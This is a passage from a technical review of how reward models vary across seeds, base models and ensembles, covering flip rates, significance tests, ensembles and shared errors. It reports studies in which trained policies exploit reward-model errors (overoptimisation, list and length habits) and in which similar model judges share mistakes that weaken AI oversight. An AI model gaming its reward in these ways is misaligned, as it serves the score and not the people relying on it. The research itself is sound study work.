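| Only the rounding in the hardware | The seed, the comparisons, the raters and the pretrained model |
| The fine-tuning seed | The comparisons, the raters and the pretrained model |
| The sample of comparisons, or the raters | The raters' instructions and the pretrained model |
| The pretraining seed | The design of the base model, its source of text, the comparisons and the raters |
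| The family of the base model | The comparisons and the raters |

Options lower in the table do not include all the changes listed above them. For example, changing the base model while keeping the same comparisons removes the base model as a shared cause of error but leaves the comparisons as another. A developer should change several things at once to measure the total variation, and one at a time to find its source.

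Repeating a run with the same seed gives a baseline for the other tests. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the average benchmark score of language models tuned directly on preference data had a standard deviation of 0.003 across five seeds and 0.004 across five reruns of one seed, so the seed had no measurable effect beyond the hardware noise.

A test of the fine-tuning seed should vary every random step. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the order of the data, the starting values of the added weights and the random sampling of answers during reinforcement learning, and reran every stage of training for each seed. Sharing part of the training between runs reduces the variation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models gave different scores to the same answers, but they were ten output layers added to one partly trained model, so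 they had more in common than ten fully retrained models would.

To test how much the results depend on the particular comparisons, a developer can train models on resampled data. For each new training set, the developer draws prompts at random with replacement until the set has as many prompts as the original. All comparisons for a prompt should stay together because they are related. Each set will contain about 63% of the original prompts, some more than once, so these models may be slightly less accurate than one trained on everything. To test how much the results depend on the raters, the developer can divide the raters into groups, train one model per group on the same number of comparisons, and see where the models disagree.

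*ActiveUltraFeedback* gives an idea of how much the choice of data can add to the variation between seeds. It tested two rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label, and repeated the selection and training with five seeds. The standard deviation of the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 was 0.011 under the rule with no random element of its own, and 0.025 under the rule that samples at random.

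Changing the pretraining seed takes a lot of computation. Each of the 25 BERT copies took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, although BERT is tiny by today's standards. Eisenstein and colleagues are among the few who have done this for reward models, building 25 of them from five pretrainings of T5. Changing the base model usually takes less computation, because developers can download several pretrained families. But this method cannot expose a fault that the families share, and Elle found that separately developed reward models tended to match the opinions of the same groups best.

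### Choosing what to measure

The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across runs. It can hide a great deal, because errors that one run corrects cancel out new errors that it makes:

change in accuracy = share of pairs newly right − share of pairs newly wrong

flip rate = share of pairs newly right + share of pairs newly wrong

Suppose one run is right on 700 of 1,000 pairs. A second run corrects 81 of its errors and makes 79 new ones. Accuracy rises from 70.0% to 70.2%, but the two runs make opposite choices on 160 pairs, or 16%. These disagreements may also be concentrated in one area. If 100 of the pairs are about medical advice, the first run could be right on 80 of them and the second on 55, with the second making up the loss on other pairs.

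The ResNet-50 study found flips on this scale. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across copies, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary test images on average. They differed on 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. In some of these disagreements both labels were wrong, which cannot happen when a model chooses between two answers.

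*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, gives an example from language models trained on preference data. Two runs of one method both scored 57.2% overall, but 57.0% and 55.0% on questions about a chain of four events. Two runs of another method scored 35.0% and 41.5% on those questions, but both scored 14.5% on questions about six events.

The flip rate, which is one minus the agreement rate A, is therefore more informative than the spread of accuracy. With several runs, a developer can average it over every combination of two runs. A flip matters less if human raters are also divided about the pair, so it helps to report the rate separately for pairs on which a clear majority agreed.

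When each prompt has more than two answers, a rank correlation compares how two runs order all of them. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If τ is 0.75, the runs agree on 87.5% of pairs and disagree on 12.5%. τ should be computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, because mixing answers to different prompts would bring back the offset C(x).

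When a reward model is used in best-of-n sampling, it matters whether the runs pick the same answer, and rank correlation can be a poor guide to that. Suppose two runs rank 16 answers identically except that they swap the top two. They agree on 119 of the 120 pairs, so τ is 0.98, but they pick different answers. If they instead agree on the top answer and rank the other 15 in opposite orders, τ is −0.75, but they pick the same answer. When the runs pick different answers, human raters still have to compare those answers, because they may be equally good.

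### The seed study in *ActiveUltraFeedback*

The researchers behind *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with five seeds to learn how far they could trust their own comparisons. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model, not people, judged the answers. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, which has six parts:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, one seed run five times |
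|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Maths | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Average of the six | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The average is steadier than any of its parts, mostly because averaging cancels out some of their variation. If the six parts varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. The observed figure is a little lower, so a seed that did badly on one part tended to do better on another. A developer who mainly cares about safety can expect a spread of about 0.036, more than three times the headline figure.

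The largest spread was on Ties, the part with near-equal answers. The researchers conclude that the random choices in training strongly affect how well a model detects subtle differences in preference.

Repeating one seed is no substitute for testing different ones. On the Focus part, the five reruns of one seed clustered tightly, but their average was 0.051 below the average of the five different seeds, a gap more than eight times the reruns' standard deviation.

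Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the overall estimate of 0.011 is compatible with a true value from 0.007 to 0.032.

### A gap that depends on the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a much less visible kind of variation among reward models built on different base models. The study covered ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored a list of possible one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

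The list came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad values. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect.

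The gap also affected the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a policy is trained to earn high scores. Among the top ten answers from each model's whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

These ten models also differed in their size, training data and developers, so comparing them is not enough to show that the base model caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. The gap appeared again. It was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 comparisons.

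The researchers also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two did not close even at 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a marked gap between Llama and Gemma. The training method for those two models was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings as well.

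Before any reward training, the original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same gap in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma did.

Christian and colleagues kept the seeds fixed, so they did not measure how much the gap varies from run to run. Still, an ordinary seed test would almost certainly have missed the gap, because every run would have started from the same base model, either Llama or Gemma, with the same leaning, and would have scored words like "freedom" similarly. Even a new pretraining seed might not have revealed the leaning if it comes from the pretraining text or the design of the model family.

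The case also complicates the distinction between failing differently and failing alike. The leaning looks like a structural fault when only the fine-tuning seed changes, because every run has it. But changing the base model shows that the comparisons allow more than one outcome, which is underspecification. Where the two families rank the same words differently, they can't both match the raters, but the difference doesn't show which is closer. The evidence is limited to one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words.

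### When one model beats another

Seed variation also affects claims that one training method is better than another. If each method has been run once, the better score may be due to a lucky seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what this does to the evidence. They add the seed variance of both methods to the usual uncertainty:

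variance of the measured lead = variance from the test sample + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across seeds. A larger test set reduces only the first term. If both δs are one percentage point, the lead has a standard deviation of 1.4 points even with an unlimited test set. A measured lead of one point then leaves about a 24% chance that the other method is really as good or better. The lead would have to be about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues with test sets of realistic size, the required lead was above three points.

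Their figures come from medical imaging, and they took the seed variation from studies with at most a few hundred test images. They expect less overall variation on larger test sets, so they may have overstated the problem there. But the formula works with any measured spread. With the spread of 0.011 found for the reward model in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.026 on RewardBench 2. *ActiveUltraFeedback* treated a difference of 0.02 as significant.

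Averaging five runs of each method cuts the seed variances to a fifth, which lowers the threshold in the example from 2.3 points to about one. This matters for choosing a method, but a developer who only has to choose between two finished models can ignore seed variance and compare them on enough test data, since nobody will be retraining them.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for variation across both seeds and test examples. It samples a set of seeds and a set of test examples, both with replacement, and calculates the average difference between the methods. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share in which the supposedly better method does worse. If both methods start from the same pretrained copies, each repetition should use the same copies for both, which removes the variation they share.

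"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" uses bootstrap resampling to compare two ways of reducing gender stereotypes in BERT. Retraining from scratch on altered text seemed to work better than adding a short period of extra training, with an average difference in correlation of 0.064. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks convincing. But resampling only the 60 occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, so the apparent advantage could easily have been chance.

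*ActiveUltraFeedback* contains a similar case. In its main comparison, the deterministic rule for choosing which pairs to label produced a better reward model than the random one, by 0.027 on RewardBench 2. When the researchers repeated both with five seeds, the average lead was 0.005, well within the noise. Both rules also scored higher in the main comparison than their five-seed averages, one of them by more than seeds alone are likely to explain, so other settings may have differed too.

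Luck can also enter during development, because developers often adjust a method while looking at results from one seed, which can tailor the method to that seed. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which proposes a new way to train language models on preferences, therefore reports its development seed separately and compares its method with an established one on three new seeds. The new method won each time, by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points.

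## Combining runs into an ensemble: what it repairs and what it leaves wrong

A developer who has trained five reward models for a seed test can also combine them into an ensemble, using a rule that turns their scores for each answer into a single score. Afrin and Shihab showed that averaging the scores reduces the error that differs from run to run but leaves the shared error unchanged. The benefit therefore depends on how much of each kind of error the models have, which depends on what the developer varied between them.

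### Rules for combining scores

The most common rules take the mean of the scores, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose five runs score answer A at 3.0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and answer B at 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
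| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.74 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

The mean picks A because a single run rates it very highly. If that run is wrong, the more cautious rules avoid its mistake. But the minimum can also reject a good answer because one run wrongly gives it a very low score. If all five runs scored A at about 3.0, every rule would pick A, even if it were the worse answer.

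All the rules except the mean need scores with a common zero, because each run can add its own constant C(x) to its scores for a prompt x. In a mean, these constants add the same amount to every answer, so they cannot change which answer wins. But if one run's scores for a prompt are all ten points lower than the others', taking the minimum always selects that run's score, and the ensemble ranks the answers as that run alone would.

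Offsets also distort the spread between runs. Suppose one run scores A at 1 and B at 0, and another scores both at 0. The runs differ by 1 on A and agree on B. Adding 5 to both of the second run's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the runs now differ by 4 on A and 5 on B. A rule that penalises spread would switch from penalising A more to penalising B more.

Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this during training with the loss term described earlier. For models that are already trained and used in best-of-n, a developer can take each run's scores for the n answers to a prompt and subtract their average.

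### An ensemble against a synthetic standard

To test whether an ensemble prevents overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) instead used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. In half of the set-ups, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

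Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different seeds. The seed determined the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then optimised a policy against the ensemble and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

The best-of-n experiments used values of n up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance showed no overoptimisation, but taking the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

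Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final quality.

The spread between members helps explain why caution worked. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy trained against the mean, but grew by only about 20% when the training objective penalized it. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy trained against the mean can exploit whichever member overrates its answers.

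### Five pretraining seeds by five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks. For summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, they trained the reward models on human preferences. For writing news summaries consistent with the source, they used examples labelled for whether one text follows from another. Each task had the 25 T5 reward models described earlier at each of three sizes.

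The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But they often chose different answers in best-of-n. The table shows how often two of these models chose the same answer out of 16, where chance would give about 6%.

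| Task | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 55% | 44% |

Models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time at all three sizes.

Two models might choose different summaries that are equally good, so their scores are more informative than their choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score was 2.21 higher for its picks than for a single random summary. For the same picks, the increase was 1.96 when scored by other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version, and only 1.68 when scored by models with a different pretraining seed. So about a quarter of the improvement disappeared when models with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. Only about half as much disappeared with models that had the same pretraining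 seed, which suggests that they shared some of the chooser's errors.

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training continued, especially under a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. Agreement measured before optimisation therefore overstates how much the same reward models will agree afterwards.

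### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five models at a time. Some ensembles had five different pretraining seeds, and others had one pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds. A larger T5 reward model compared the chosen answers with ordinary answers from the policy. These are the win rates for the 3-billion-parameter models, using the mean to combine scores:

| What picked the answer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
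|---|---|---|
| A single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. With five pretraining seeds, the win rate on summaries ranged from 88.3% when the ensemble used the minimum score to 90.0% when it used the mean. Cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better only with smaller models on summaries.

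The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. Single models were again clearly worse than ensembles in best-of-n on both tasks. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

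In reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimisation. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty (weight 0.025), the policy's assistant replies received an average score from the T5 judge of −0.35 after training against a single model, 0.04 against an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 1.22 against an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. Doubling the penalty raised the last figure to 1.75, so even the most varied ensemble had been overoptimised under the weaker penalty. With the larger reward models, the T5 judge's scores showed no such fall for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that the T5 judge shared some of the ensembles' errors and so did not detect them.

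### Faults that every member shared

The researchers also examined what the trained policies were writing. In each task they found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members trained against separately.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post doubled too.
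- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

Lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected, yet several reward models independently learned to score answers with lists higher. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and training made this effect much larger.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the members didn't disagree about these answers. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but too little about cases far from that data. Optimisation can move a policy's answers into that region, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

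As a simpler example, suppose five researchers each measure a different group of children aged five to ten and fit a straight line to their heights. The five lines will be very similar, with heights rising by about 6 cm a year. If extended to age 40, all five lines predict a height of more than three metres. Combining these predictions by any of the rules above would give the same absurd answer, and comparing them would not reveal the error because they agree.

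### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both found ensembles better than single models, and in both studies reinforcement learning could still overoptimise an ensemble when the KL penalty was too weak. Their conclusions differ more than their results do. Coste et al. report that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein et al. conclude that ensembles only reduce it.

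The most important difference is the source of the quality standard. In the study by Coste and colleagues, the gold model supplied the labels and then graded the results. If it scored long answers too highly, an ensemble that learned to do the same would have scored well. The errors added to the labels were random, so they did not introduce a consistent bias. This design can show whether an ensemble removes the errors made in learning from the gold model, but it can't detect a bias in the gold model itself. Eisenstein and colleagues also used models as judges, but by examining the answers directly they found biases that their main judge could have shared.

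Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a new policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the KL divergence during 3,000 steps of training. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence, and so may not have exploited every fault in the reward. This objection applies only to reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues applied far more optimization pressure, choosing from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64.

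Developers who use human comparisons will probably get results closer to those of Eisenstein and colleagues, because real raters make consistent errors as well as random ones.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computation to score each answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the models' weights, the numbers inside each network, into one model. This works only if the models all start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough that the average is also a good model. Averaging networks trained from scratch usually doesn't produce a working model. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, which helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

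The researchers trained reward models to judge Reddit summaries, using labels from a large language model instead of people. A policy trained against the weight-averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, which the same language model judged. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model also memorised fewer of the false labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' scores.

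They explain this with a simplified model of what each run learns. Suppose a share p of the runs learn to use some feature of the answers, such as politeness. Averaging the runs' scores multiplies the feature's influence by p, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p². A quirk picked up by one run in five therefore keeps 20% of its influence under the first method and 4% under the second. A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full influence under both.

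Ramé and colleagues regard this as an advantage because features found by every run are more likely to generalise. That is plausible for quirks caused by false labels, but runs can learn a bonus for length just as consistently. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, tested WARM and two other kinds of reward model where biased answers also tended to be better. All three scored the biased answers higher on average and made the bias more common in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

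Another design saves compute by having the ensemble members share most of one network, with a separate output layer for each. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three such layers with three separate reward models and found similar resistance to overoptimisation. The test again used a gold model, with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so it does not show whether members that share so much would detect the faults found in models trained on human comparisons.

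### Whether different model families make different mistakes

If a new pretraining seed helps, combining models from different companies might help more, since they also differ in design and training data. Three studies have measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. Most of the models studied date from 2023 to 2025, and nearly all were general language models that answer questions or give verdicts, rather than models trained to output a reward.

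*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On another, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

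Comparing the models' agreement with guessing overstates how much their errors depend on each other, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent models too. Comparing pairs of models with each other gives better evidence. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and sharing a base design added about 8 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

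They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. They measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. The errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, though noise in the human ratings accounts for part of this.

In a comparison of two answers, models that are both wrong always agree, so the measure used by Kim and colleagues says nothing. A measure called error consistency works for this case:

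error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. The two runs in the earlier example were each 70% accurate, so their expected agreement is 58%, but they agreed on 94% of pairs. Their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.86, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical errors.

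Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to cover questions with more than two options and the probabilities models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A developer who builds an ensemble from the best available models may therefore get less variety than one who picks weaker models.

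Similarity can also bias the verdicts. In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). If reward models do the same, an ensemble built entirely from the policy's model family could favour the policy's typical mistakes.

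The most direct test of a mixed panel is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, vote on whether one sentence follows from another and on similar questions. Each item in the three datasets had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as correct. Based on how correlated their errors were, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On RewardBench, where models pick the better of two answers, they were worth 2.0.

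The panel's majority vote was correct on 92.7% of the RewardBench items. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%, and the best single judge reached 95.5%. Identifying the best judge required knowing the correct answers, but anyone with enough labelled comparisons can do the same.

Using models from different companies made little difference. On one dataset, the errors of two models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Among more elaborate voting methods, the best stable one recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared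 errors.

People's errors overlapped less. Kohli drew ten human labels at a time from the same data and found that they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it could miss habits that particular people repeat from item to item.

### Recent tests under optimisation

These studies used fixed sets of questions, but training a policy against a reward is more likely to expose the reward's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without using the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that evaluator models gave to "Yes" when asked whether each solution was right. One version used four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its reward was smoother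 than a single evaluator's, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had also happened with one evaluator.

The four evaluators were not specially trained as judges, and one was the model being trained, which makes the test harder than usual. Still, if they had failed on unrelated solutions, the policy would have had more trouble finding ones that kept raising their average score.

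Reward models also share biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five recent ones and found that the well-known biases towards length, overconfidence and agreeing with the user persist.

Mathematical guarantees for ensembles assume that the members have no such shared biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average of several reward models approaches the true reward as their number grows, and that a policy trained against the average then also improves on the true reward. The proof treats the models as independent draws scattered around the true reward. Runs that share comparisons and a pretrained model don't meet this condition.

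### Choosing members and knowing when to stop

A developer should choose ensemble members that differ in whatever is likely to cause the errors. The options are the same as in a seed test. More fine-tuning seeds are enough for random variation in fine-tuning, but errors from pretraining require different pretraining seeds or base models. If the errors come from the raters, only new judgements from other people can help.

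Variety does not make up for poor accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of ten reward models instead of six, overoptimisation came later but the policy's best result was no better, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and on the main dataset, removing any one of six of them made the panel more accurate.

For two models with error variances V₁ and V₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the average of their scores has an error variance of

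(V₁ + V₂ + 2ρ√(V₁V₂)) / 4

If the second model's error variance is twice the first's, the average is better than the first model alone only if ρ is below about 0.35. With equal variances, any correlation below 1 gives some improvement, but the improvement shrinks quickly. Going from J to J + 1 equally good members removes a further share of a single model's error variance equal to

(1 − ρ) / (J(J + 1))

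At a correlation of 0.8 between members, adding a second member removes 10% of a single member's variance, a fifth removes 1% and a sixth 0.7%. At 0.4, the reductions are 30%, 3% and 2%. Coste and colleagues similarly found a noticeable gain from a fourth member and usually very little from a fifth. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% as many independent votes as all nine.

Money for another ensemble member could instead pay for a larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues reported results for ensembles of five reward models with 770 million parameters each, about 3.9 billion in total, and for a single model with 3 billion. On Reddit summaries, the single large model had a win rate of 85.3%, while the ensembles reached 81.4% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.0% with different pretraining seeds. On assistant replies, the large model had a win rate of 77.9%, and the ensembles had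 77.6% and 79.2%, respectively. Using five fine-tuning seeds was slightly worse than using one larger model on both tasks, while using five pretraining seeds was about as good or better, leaving aside the considerable computation needed for pretraining. The two approaches can also be combined, since Coste and colleagues still found gains from ensembles at their largest reward model size.

To decide whether to add a particular model, the developer can run the ensemble with and without it on held-out human comparisons and count the choices that become right and those that become wrong. Small gains are hard to confirm this way. Suppose a sixth member changes the ensemble's choice on 4% of pairs and raises accuracy by half a percentage point. With 1,000 pairs, that is about 22 corrections against 18 new errors, which could easily be chance. The gain would reach twice its standard error only with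 around 6,400 pairs. The sixth member would also add a fifth to the compute needed to score each answer, so a developer who cannot detect its benefit with the available comparisons has little reason to keep it.

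## Using disagreement to flag doubtful judgements

A developer who has several runs of a reward model can also use them to flag individual judgements that may be wrong. Comparing runs won't reveal mistakes that all of them make, because the runs agree on those. But the pairs on which the runs differ most may contain a disproportionate share of the other mistakes, and the developer could send those pairs to human raters. This saves effort only if pairs with large disagreement usually have large errors.

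### Two kinds of uncertainty

A preference model may predict a probability of 50% because its training data contains too little that resembles the pair being compared. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. The model may also predict 50% because people are split over the pair. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would only give a more precise estimate of the split.

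Suppose five runs judge two pairs of answers. The first pair is two translations into a dialect that the training data hardly cover, and almost every speaker of the dialect would prefer answer A. The second pair is a brief reply and a detailed one, and raters split evenly between them. The table gives each run's probability that people prefer answer A.

| | Unfamiliar pair | Divisive pair |
|---|---|---|
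| Run 1 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Run 2 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Run 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Run 4 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Run 5 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Epistemic part | 0.099 | 0.0003 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.151 | 0.2497 |

The last two rows come from a standard formula, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences. If p is one run's probability and p̄ is the average over runs, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p between runs + average of p(1 − p)

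The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.25 for both pairs. The first term on the right is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part.

Counting votes would miss the difference between the two pairs above, because two of the five runs choose A in both. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), a study of simulated control tasks, measures disagreement as q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that choose the first option. This measure is 0.24 for both pairs. A developer who wants to find unfamiliar pairs should therefore compare the runs' probabilities or score differences.

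Both parts are estimates. The aleatoric part is accurate only if each run's probabilities match how raters split, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward models are often too confident when raters disagree. The epistemic part is too small if all the runs make the same prediction about the unfamiliar dialect.

### Asking people about the pairs in dispute

One way to test disagreement is to see whether it helps choose which pairs people should label, which is called active learning. If disagreement identifies pairs the model hasn't learned about, labelling those pairs should improve the model faster than labelling random ones.

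Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one. Three networks learned to predict these choices, each from its own random resample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three predictions varied most.

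Christiano and colleagues compared this selection with random selection, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Gleave and Irving (2022) later summarized the results in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, writing that the method made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks.

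The comparison was also easier than a test with human raters would have been, because its labels came from each task's true score. Apart from ties, every pair had one right answer. This left almost no aleatoric uncertainty, so when the networks disagreed about a pair, they could nearly always still learn from it.

Later work on control tasks has had similarly mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting comparisons by disagreement helped a simulated robot arm on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that selecting by disagreement beat random selection on a simulated running robot, with the largest gain after 50 initial comparisons. The researchers suggest that 25 comparisons were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement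 was informative, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without any selection.

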